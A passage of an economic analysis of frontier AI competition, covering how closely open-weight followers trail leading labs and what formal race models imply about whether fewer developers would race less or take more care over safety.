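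The frontier result is less certain than the percentages suggest. OpenAI and others don't publish their training compute, so the study used one website's estimates for the large proprietary models, although compute was still the dominant factor without them. The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It put GPT-4.5's training at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI speculatively estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, a later and more capable reasoning model. If both guesses are even roughly right, the frontier advanced in 2025 with a training run about one-sixtieth as large. But OpenAI's total computing power was growing quickly at the time, so this doesn't mean frontier research had become cheap.

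### How followers stay so close

More efficient algorithms can't fully explain how close the followers are. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 27 months to match the leader's current model. If both labs also double their spending every eight months, the smaller lab stays about 13 months behind.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the best proprietary models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon is a large company, so open-weight models this close to the frontier don't always come from developers with little money.

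Other tests show a longer gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some of the followers' apparent progress may therefore come from preparing for known tests. Raschka also notes that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

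All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this lag from the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. If the leaders have just made a large jump, a follower could be three months behind by the usual measure and still need a year to catch up.

Some followers seem to catch up using about a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, against 150 for GPT-5, a difference within the margin of error.

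Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considered how a lab could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. The lab might invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). Invention and copying also help the leaders, who have excellent researchers and read what others publish, but distillation helps the follower more.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, may need little data. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might amount to 100 billion tokens (fragments of text). DeepSeek used only about 4 billion tokens to pass on the abilities of its reasoning model R1 to smaller models. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments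 than on final training runs, so imitation hasn't freed them from the cost of research.

### When a small lab has the better idea

A small lab that invents a better method could still lose its advantage to the leaders. A method that works well with little compute will probably work even better with a lot, and the leaders already have the data centres. They can copy a published method within months, while the small lab would need one or two years to turn even a vast sum of money into comparable computing power. By then the leaders would have used its idea on a larger scale.

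The spread of reasoning models suggests copying can be this fast. Several developers followed OpenAI's o1 within months, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. These labs were copying a leader, but there's no obvious reason a leader would take longer to copy a small lab. Epoch AI adds that some innovations, including the transformer, save proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

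A lab could keep its method secret, or rent chips instead of building data centres. Either way, investors would have to pay for frontier-scale computing before the leaders worked out the method. xAI joined the leading group within a few years, but it did so by buying an enormous number of chips.

The loss of small labs would slow the leaders more if those labs produced many of the best ideas. DeepSeek has contributed useful methods, but according to Epoch AI, many of the most notable advances, such as modern language models and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. The leaders therefore do depend on small labs, but apparently only to a limited extent.

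### Do followers hurry the leaders?

Goldstein and Salib think a new frontier model earns high profits only until followers offer something similar, so the leader must build a better model to earn them again. They think this benefits the public. They are sympathetic to the argument for slowing AI because of its dangers, but treat it as a separate question.

Delaying a release only postpones a developer's income if competitors can't start copying the model until it comes out, but the developer loses some of that income for good if a competitor is catching up independently. Suppose a new model earns its developer an extra $1 billion a month until another company matches it. If the only competitor is an imitator that needs six months after the release to copy it, the model earns $6 billion whether it comes out on January 1 or March 1. If an independent rival will reach the same level on July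 1 regardless, the January release earns $6 billion and the March release only $4 billion.

Most real followers are partly independent of the leaders. They learn from the leaders' released models, but they also do their own research and benefit from more efficient algorithms, so they would keep getting closer if the leaders paused. Still, a follower should put less pressure on the leaders to move quickly than another company at the frontier would.

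Imitation can also weaken the incentive to do research. If followers could imitate the model in the example in only three months, it would earn $3 billion instead of $6 billion. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI may be near the top of the inverted-U that Corrigan described, the point at which competition produces the most innovation. They give no measurement showing whether faster imitation would now speed up the leaders or slow them down.

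The effect on prices is easier to see. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), a Mozilla executive said that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. The usual saving is smaller, however. The investor Tunguz calculated in July 2026 that the median leading open-weight model was about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest was roughly 90% cheaper. This competition is also fairly new. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in 2025, but that newer Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

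Followers can also create pressure through national security. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American models on important tests, Axios reported. A government that sees its lead as a margin of safety may want its developers to hurry, even if the follower takes none of their customers.

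### Would higher costs hit followers too?

A fixed regulatory cost becomes a larger obstacle, relative to training, as imitation gets cheaper. The $100 million annual licence imagined earlier would cost about 20 times as much as DeepSeek's final training run for V3. If training costs kept halving for two more years, the same run would cost about $0.6 million, but the fee would still be $100 million.

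A rule based on training compute might instead narrow the gap between leaders and followers, because a follower that needs little compute can avoid costs that the leaders must pay. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each took less than 10²⁵ operations to train, below even the European threshold for the heaviest duties.

Higher chip prices would affect both leaders and followers. If a follower's budget stays constant, a 30% price rise sets it back by about three months, the time better algorithms take to offset the increase. If the leaders face the same increase and also keep their budgets constant, the gap doesn't have to change.

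American export controls have made it harder for Chinese developers to obtain advanced chips. They have still stayed in the field, trailing the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. They can still rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, so their survival doesn't show that followers could withstand a complete loss of supply.

The leaders could raise followers' costs by keeping their best models private or offering them only to selected customers, which would make distillation much harder. But the leaders would also give up some of the revenue that pays for the next model, and followers could keep improving their own methods in the meantime.

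## The view that fewer developers would race less

If higher costs left only two or three frontier developers, they might hurry less and take more care, because each would have fewer rivals to lose customers to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Developers might also give more weight to the danger of an AI disaster. If a disaster would hurt the whole industry, a developer with four rivals can ignore most of the harm its haste might do to the others, while a monopolist would bear all of the industry's losses. The evidence for this view comes mostly from formal models, since nobody can run an experiment that changes the number of firms in the AI industry.

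### Skimping on safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman proposed an early model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

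A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

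s = µ/(e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. It increases with µ, because when capabilities differ widely a team gains little by skimping.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

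| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams increases the danger in every case compared. The danger is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, a result that surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

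Extra teams make the race safer in one case, when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6 and the same enmity, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster still rises, from 8% with two teams to 19% with five.

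### Which developer leaves

These results come from comparing groups of randomly chosen teams, but higher costs tend to remove the weakest developers, and that changes the results considerably when capabilities are public.

In that version of the model, the leader's safety depends only on Δ, its lead over the second team:

s = Δ/e,

again up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the team in last place goes bankrupt, the lead is still 0.3 and the chance is still 40%. If the second team goes bankrupt instead, and the next one is 0.5 behind, the leader takes no risk at all. Larger fields are more dangerous in this version only because the best two of many random teams tend to be close together. The exit of a lab like MiniMax would leave the danger where it was.

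Frontier developers today are probably closer to this version than to the one in which nobody knows anything, because outside testers rank their released models every month. At least one developer has also made its caution depend on its lead. In late February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy, narrowing the conditions under which it would delay a potentially catastrophic model. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), its promise to delay now holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The loss of several small labs wouldn't give Anthropic such a lead, though a serious setback at OpenAI or Google might.

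But the developer that is behind may be the more dangerous one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people played a game in which they chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led players to choose the unsafe option. The researchers varied how risky that option was for the player but not the number of players, so their experiment can't show whether a third competitor would have led to more unsafe choices.

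Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. A merger can reduce enmity between teams as well as their number, whereas a bankruptcy reduces only the number. Their model also covers only who wins the race and how carefully, not how long it takes.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their money and chips between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and making it safe. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts more of them to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

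In the model, a firm can expect to gain from somebody achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, every firm expects to lose, but they all race anyway. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, this is because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part. In Dziuda's words, the firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

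An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster is worth −60 to every firm. With five equal firms and a 50% chance of disaster, each firm expects 0.5 × 100/5 − 0.5 × 60 = −20, so all five would prefer that AGI never came. But a firm that dropped out while the others carried on would expect −30, so each stays in. With two firms and a 30% chance of disaster, each expects 0.7 × 100/2 − 0.3 × 60 = 17, so both would rather be in the race than have AGI never come.

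Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. Below the same critical number, it also makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety, but above that number it makes a catastrophe more likely.

A policy that raises costs and reduces the number of firms has different effects depending on how many firms remain. Above the critical number, both changes reduce the danger, because fewer firms means less racing and poorer firms move more slowly. Below it, the exits still reduce the danger, but higher costs increase it because the remaining firms have less to spend on safety.

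The effect therefore depends again on the type of cost. If a licence fee removes small labs and the remaining developers rent the chips those labs gave up, fewer firms share a pool of about the same size, and this model predicts less speed and less danger. A tax on chips that removed nobody would delay AGI but, in a field that was already small, make it more dangerous when it came. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving the rest enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities. A general rise in costs limits the number of competitors but makes it harder for the rest to pursue both.

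It is hard to tell whether five frontier developers are above or below the critical number, because that depends on how much they value winning and how likely they think a disaster is. The conclusion about the number of developers also depends on how the model is built, and Polborn has written another model that supports the opposite conclusion.

### What a month's delay must be worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how many months an extra competitor might add to or cut from a "takeoff period". This period begins with the first AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses top human experts in every field. In the model, each lab keeps 5% of its compute for safety, chooses a share for capabilities research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Its compute doubles every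 six months regardless of the share it chooses.

A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the risks of each dangerous model. In most of Gan's calculations, the first effect is larger, so delay makes catastrophe less likely.

Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a probability of 75%. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month reduces cumulative hazard by at least

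N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less income is worth for each month it is delayed. Gan sets r at 0.25%.

The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much a head start helps a lab win the commercial prize for leadership. Each month ahead multiplies the lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ). Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

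The last term, π, is the prize's share of everything at stake. If the prize is worth Π, and each lab that survives the period is worth B even without the prize, then π = Π/(Π + N × B). Gan sets Π at three times B, so π = 0.5 with three labs.

The formula comes from comparing what one lab gains and loses by waiting. The lab accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard, so its delay removes only 1/N of the danger that a month's delay by everyone would remove. By waiting, it loses r in postponed income and κ(N − 1)π/N in worse odds of the prize. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition. The first term contains N because each lab ignores most of the hazard, and the second contains N − 1 because the lab could take the prize from any of its rivals.

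With three labs, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, so a month's delay must cut cumulative hazard by 0.083. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains or loses ground, and the industry takes all of the hazard into account. The hurdle is then just r, or 0.25%, the same as for a single lab without rivals.

| Field | Hurdle per month | Research share | Length of takeoff, months | Chance of catastrophe |
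|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five labs | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Four labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Any number under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In this model, going from five labs to four changes nothing, because in both cases the labs put everything except their safety share into research. Going from four to three adds 3.4 months to the takeoff period, and going from three to two adds almost ten more. The model therefore implies that a cost increase that slightly reduced a large field would not slow AI, but one that left only two labs would slow it meaningfully.

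In the model, a large cut in research produces a fairly modest delay. Two labs devote less than a quarter of the share of compute to research that three labs do, but they take only about 50% longer. This is because research output grows with the square root of the compute put into it, and a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each level.

Other changes could do as much as removing a competitor while leaving all three labs in business. If a head start were half as decisive, three labs would take 29.4 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%, slightly better than with two labs at the original sensitivity. With a common rule that could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, three labs would take 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

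### How much rests on the inputs

The three-lab row in that table is an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would put half their compute into research. The other rows show what follows if those starting values are right. Gan describes the calibration as illustrative and doesn't present it as an estimate of the real danger.

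The way the model divides up the hazard is a more serious problem for the view that fewer developers would race less. In the main version, each of N labs causes 1/N of a total hazard that doesn't depend on N. If one of three labs closes, each of the other two becomes responsible for half the hazard instead of a third, although its own work is no more dangerous than before. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the strategic effect of the number of labs, and also tries a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, however many others there are.

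The hurdle in that version is

3r + 3κ × (1 − 1/N) × π.

The research share that labs choose is 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Two labs therefore move at the same pace as five, and a field that shrinks from five labs to three speeds up a little. This happens because each additional lab lowers the value of the prize relative to everything else at stake, and beyond three labs this outweighs the effect of having another rival to beat.

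Fewer labs would still be safer in this fixed-hazard version. Two labs produce 60% less cumulative hazard than five working at the same speed, because there are fewer places where something can go wrong. This version seems the better guide to what would happen if a real lab left the industry, because that lab's accident risk would disappear rather than pass to its competitors. It supports the claim that fewer developers would mean less danger, but gives little support to the idea that they would go more slowly.

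Gan's model also holds each lab's compute fixed as the number of labs changes. In reality, the survivors might buy or rent a failed lab's compute, but in the model this makes no difference when the labs are below the 95% limit. If two survivors split a third lab's chips equally, each would have 50% more compute and could still finish in 27.7 months after lowering its research share from 11% to about 7%. Each would choose to lower its share because the hurdle doesn't depend on how many chips a lab has.

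By the same logic, more expensive chips wouldn't slow the three labs. If each could afford 23% fewer chips, it would shift some from customers to research, raising research's share from 50% to 65%, and still finish after 18 months. Few real developers could do that for long, since customers pay for the chips. The model leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' aims, so it's a poor guide to how costs affect the labs that remain. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager had already addressed the price of compute directly in a 2023 paper.

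The result depends even more on how likely the labs think a catastrophe is. The hazard that a month's delay removes is proportional to the total hazard at full speed. If the chance of catastrophe were 25% instead of 75%, a month's delay would cut cumulative hazard by at most about 2.2%, far less than the 5.0% that two labs require to accept the delay. Two labs would then race at the 95% limit, just as four or five do.

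Gan avoids this result in the 25% case by choosing a new κ of about 0.01. With that value, a full year's head start improves a lab's odds by only about 12%, which seems very little for an industry whose leaders are so anxious about falling behind. If the chance of catastrophe is below 12%, no value of κ makes three labs settle on a research share of 50%. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5–10%, though these should be lower than the model's figure because they don't assume a full-speed takeoff. Two developers would therefore go noticeably more slowly than three only if they thought the danger was very high or the rewards of arriving first were rather small.

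The prize might also grow as labs leave. If it doubled when the third lab left, the two-lab hurdle in the main version would be 6.1% instead of 5.0%. However large the prize became, the two-lab hurdle couldn't exceed 8.0%, which is still slightly below the three-lab hurdle. So this objection weakens Gan's result but doesn't overturn it.

### Costs that pay for safety

Some costs come from required safety work, and Gan's model can represent a rule that makes every lab use more of its compute for safety research. In the model, if three racing labs must raise their safety share from 5% to 10%, they also raise their share for capabilities research from 50% to 59%. If the safety share must be 25%, they put all the remaining 75% into capabilities research. They do this by using less compute to serve customers, and they speed up because the extra safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous.

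The rule still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 67.5% in the first case and to 53.6% in the second, about as low as with two labs and the original safety share. But under a common rule on research shares, the same 25% for safety would reduce the chance to 4.1%. Gan applies this comparison to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

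### Why publishing everything would slow the labs

Gan finds that if three labs each published all their findings about capabilities immediately, they would slow down as much as they would under a common rule. They would all work from the same frontier, so a lab that did more research would advance its rivals as much as itself. The extra research couldn't improve its odds of winning the prize, so the labs would no longer have a contest to win.

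The labs would also stop ignoring the hazard. When the frontiers are separate, a lab that hurries gets the full benefit of finishing sooner but counts only 1/N of the added danger. On a shared frontier, its research brings forward everyone's arrival by 1/N of the usual amount and adds 1/N of the usual danger. These fractions cancel, leaving the hurdle at r. If Gan removes only the contest and keeps the frontiers separate, the labs still finish in 55 months instead of 69, and the chance of catastrophe is 12% instead of 6%.

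This can be reconciled with Goldstein and Salib's view that followers hurry the leader. Their followers need some months to catch up, which gives the leader a period of high profits to race for. Instant and complete publication removes that period. Real open-weight releases fall far short of that standard, since they appear months after the leaders' models and rarely reveal everything about how the developer trained them. Gan accepts that a delay before publication, secret research or a foreign rival that reads everything and publishes nothing would each bring back part of the race.

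### Slowing down alone

A developer that found the race too dangerous could also slow down on its own, and the number of rivals affects how they would respond. Suppose one of Gan's three labs cuts its research share from 50% to 0.06%, the level under a common rule. The other two slow down as well, but only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs.

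Milder restraint is about as inefficient. If the lab drops to 10%, its rivals go to 46% and the chance of catastrophe is 68%. If all three dropped to 10%, the chance would be 52%.

When one of N labs slows down a little, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times a lab's value without the prize, and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs this threshold is zero, so any prize makes the rival slow down. The prize must exceed three times that value with three labs, eight times with four, and fifteen times with five. One lab's restraint is therefore more likely to spread when there are fewer labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect competitors to slow down when one lab credibly commits to a more cautious pace, which can leave all of them better off.

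Neither result shows that a developer would choose to be the first to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines the next step, in which two firms hold back together. In its model, firms that are level with each other pause as long as they haven't gone too far beyond what is safe.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

Having a competitor can sometimes give a developer a reason to delay a release. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) modeled two firms that each have a new AI product and don't know whether it is safe. Each firm can release its product now, or test it first and decide in the next period. A release shows everyone whether the product is safe. Since developers use similar methods, one firm's failure suggests that the other's product may also be unsafe.

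Under their formulas, competing firms can rush to release. Suppose there is a 55% chance that both products are unsafe and a 45% chance that both are safe, and tests detect every fault. A safe product earns 1 in each period for the firms that sell it, an unsafe one loses them 1, and a firm that releases early keeps 80% of the market. If both firms wait to test, each expects 0.225. If only one releases now, it expects 0.26 and the other expects 0.09. If both release now, each expects 0.175. Releasing now is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both release and end up worse off than if both had waited. With the same numbers, a firm without a rival would test before releasing.

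With poorer tests and a smaller advantage for the early firm, the opposite can happen. Suppose the products have a 60% chance of being unsafe, tests catch 80% of unsafe products, and the early firm keeps only 60% of the market. Each firm's expected profit is 0.10 if both release now and 0.092 if both wait. But if only one releases now, its expected profit is 0.04, while the firm that waits can expect 0.16 because it learns from the other's experience at no risk. Each firm therefore waits for the other to go first, and neither releases in the first period. Both expect slightly less profit than if they had both released, though the public may be better off if an unsafe product would do great harm.

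As the products become more dangerous, the firms typically go from rushing to waiting too long, and then to a point where they would hold back even if they acted together. Choi and colleagues find that a rush becomes more likely as the early firm's advantage grows. It also becomes more likely as the two technologies become more alike, because then both are more likely to prove safe, and each firm has more reason to claim the market first. Frontier developers are alike in this way because they train similar models by similar methods.

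The model always has two firms, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a third or a fifth, and it concerns the release of finished products more than the pace of research. However, it does include one of the costs that developers face, which is liability for unsafe products. In the first example, this liability was 1. If it rose to 1.5, each firm would do better to wait whatever the other did, and the rush would end without either firm going out of business.

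## The view that two or three developers race as hard as many

Two companies competing for the same prize might race as hard as five, or harder, because a small advantage is worth more against one rival than against four. They might also have more resources, since a failed developer's chips, staff and customers would probably go to the survivors. On this view, higher costs would do little to reduce racing unless they left only one developer, and even a lone American developer would have Chinese competitors.

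### Two rivals as the worst case

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, starts with the physicists who feared in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone, whichever side had built the bomb. In his model of competing developers, a disaster also harms everyone, whichever developer causes it.

Each of N developers chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, a level x. A higher x makes the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe that destroys every developer. The chance of a catastrophe therefore depends only on the highest x that anyone chooses. If there is no catastrophe, developer i wins the competition with probability

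xᵢᵅ / (x₁ᵅ + x₂ᵅ + … + x_Nᵅ).

The exponent α measures how much a developer's strength affects its chance of winning. When α is near 0, the winner is almost random, and when α is very high, the strongest developer almost always wins. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1.

A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival weakens its own product without making anyone safer. So all the developers end up equally careless, even if most of them care far more about safety than about winning. Their level of care depends only on the developer with the highest π, the one keenest to win.

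That developer weighs a slightly better chance of winning against a slightly higher risk of catastrophe. The improvement in its chance is proportional to

(N − 1)/N²,

which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The expression is a developer's own chance of winning, 1/N, multiplied by the chance that someone else wins, (N − 1)/N. With α = 1, becoming 1% stronger raises a developer's chance from 50% to 50.25% against one equal rival, but only from 20% to 20.16% against four. A small improvement is less likely to decide a crowded contest. The risk hardly depends on the number of rivals, because a catastrophe destroys the developer however many others it destroys too.

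In the simple contest with entry, the same expression determined each firm's research spending, but total spending still fell as firms left. In Polborn's model the total doesn't matter, because the danger depends only on the least careful developer.

In his numerical example, the risk rises in proportion to x, and the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe (π = 0.1). The lowest risk at which no developer would gain by loosening its restrictions further is as follows.

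| Developers | (N − 1)/N² | Chance of catastrophe, α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 6.1% | 40.5% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 5.3% | 39.1% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 4.7% | 38.0% |

Polborn's own formula gives 32% instead of 38% for five developers at α = 30 because it accounts only for small changes in x. At 32%, a developer that raised x by a tenth would increase its chance of winning from 20% to 81%, which is worth the extra 3 points of risk. With these larger changes included, two is still the most dangerous number of developers, but five are only slightly safer when strength is very decisive.

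These are also the best cases. If every rival has dropped all its restrictions, a developer achieves nothing by keeping its own, so any group of two or more developers can remain completely reckless.

The ranking holds if developers value winning no more than they fear a catastrophe. That assumption seems reasonable for a disaster that kills everyone. But Polborn also applies the model to lesser disasters, such as AI suddenly replacing most jobs, and a company might gain far more from winning than it would lose from such a disaster. If π = 4 and α = 1, the chance of catastrophe is 25% with two developers, 28% with three and 26% with five.

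### When the keenest developer stays

Polborn's comparison assumes that the keenest developer is equally eager whether the field is small or large, but a larger field is more likely to include someone reckless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious party decides the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

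If each developer's π is a random number between 0 and some small maximum, the highest π averages 67% of that maximum with two developers and 75% with three. This increase cancels the fall in (N − 1)/N² from 0.25 to 0.22, so two developers would be about as reckless as three. With five, the incentive to take risks would be about 20% weaker.

The risk therefore depends on which developer leaves. In the example with α = 3, five developers face a 4.7% chance of catastrophe. If one of the more cautious developers closes, the chance rises to 5.3%. If the one keenest to win closes and the next keenest has a π of only 0.05, the chance falls to 2.8%. A licence fee would tend to remove a more cautious developer, because the keenest would pay the most to stay, provided it could find the money.

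UChicago Harris reports that a publicly funded project designed for safety could even reduce the danger by joining the race, because it would encourage private competitors to be more careful. In that case, adding a developer would do more good than removing one.

The type of cost matters here too. In a variant of Polborn's model, x is an expensive investment in the technology. A high enough marginal cost holds developers back even when strength is very decisive, and those much less eager to win fall behind instead of matching the most eager. More expensive chips could therefore make every developer less reckless without driving any out, while a licence that reduced the number of developers from five to two would make the remaining two more reckless.

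### Why the race models disagree

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so each team's carelessness is less likely to matter as the number of teams grows. The benefit of cutting safety does not shrink in the same way, so more teams usually mean more danger. In Polborn's model, the benefit shrinks as the number of developers grows, while the danger that a careless developer adds stays the same.

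Armstrong's assumption suits a race in which only the first very powerful AI matters. Polborn's is closer to the present industry, where several developers have powerful models in use at once and any of them could cause an accident. But it goes too far in making one developer's caution worthless when another is careless. If accidents at different labs are independent, four careful developers and one careless one are safer than five careless ones.

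The size of the prize matters as well. In the version of Gan's model in which each lab has a fixed hazard of its own, the pressure to hurry that comes from the prize is proportional to

(N − 1)/N² × V/(L + V/N),

where V is the value of the prize and L is what a lab would lose in a catastrophe apart from the prize. The same expression appears in Polborn's condition for how careless developers will be. He assumes that V is no larger than L, which makes two the worst number. Gan sets V at three times L, so the pressure is greatest with three labs and the same with two as with five. Here the two economists disagree more about how much winning is worth than about how racing works.

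In Gan's main version, by contrast, two labs go much more slowly than three because the model divides a fixed total hazard among the labs. That assumption describes a bankruptcy poorly, so the versions that favour fewer developers are weaker evidence about how an exit affects speed than those in which the number of developers makes little difference.

### Closely matched rivals in ordinary industries

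These models contain no data from real companies, but in *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues used data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 companies listed in London, across 17 industries. They counted each industry's patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, the inverted U that Corrigan described. Innovation peaked where profits, after the cost of capital, averaged about 5% of sales.

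Innovation can also affect competition, for instance when a firm with a better product drives out its rivals. To isolate any effect of competition on innovation, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that came from privatisations, the European single market and British antitrust rulings. They found a similar curve.

They explain it with a model in which every industry has two firms. Suppose a firm earns 10 when it is ahead of its rival and 0 when it is behind. When the two are level, each earns 4 if they compete gently and 1 if they compete fiercely. A level firm that gets ahead gains 6 under gentle competition and 9 under fierce competition, so fierce competition makes it do more research. A firm that is behind gains 4 by catching up under gentle competition but only 1 under fierce competition, so fierce competition makes it do less research.

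When competition is weak, equally advanced firms have little reason to try to get ahead of each other. Most industries therefore contain firms that are still level, and more competition would lead them to innovate more. If competition is already strong, one firm soon takes the lead in many industries and the firm behind is discouraged from trying to catch up, so more competition reduces innovation overall.

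This explanation keeps the number of firms at two and measures competition by how little they collude. Two AI developers with equally good models and falling prices could therefore be under as much pressure as five. The frontier in late 2026 looks like a level industry, with three companies leading different rankings within weeks of each other. But if only two remained and they stopped undercutting each other's prices, each would earn more while their models were equally good, and so would gain less by pulling ahead. The theory supports the view that few developers race as hard as many only if the survivors keep competing on price.

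It is hard to place AI developers on the curve. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 would put it well past the peak, but a company can lose money because competition has removed its profits or because it is spending heavily on future growth, and the measure doesn't separate the two. Leading AI developers also plainly continue their research, while the simple model leaves out research by a firm that is already ahead, because the rival automatically copies the leader's previous technology each time the leader advances.

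### What the survivors inherit

The race models also differ in how they treat firms' resources when the number of firms changes. In Gan's model, each lab keeps its own compute, so the industry's total falls when a lab closes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among however many firms there are. Polborn, a coauthor of that model, gives the developers in his own model no budget. The fixed pool seems closest to what would happen if an AI developer failed, because its chips would still exist and somebody else would use them.

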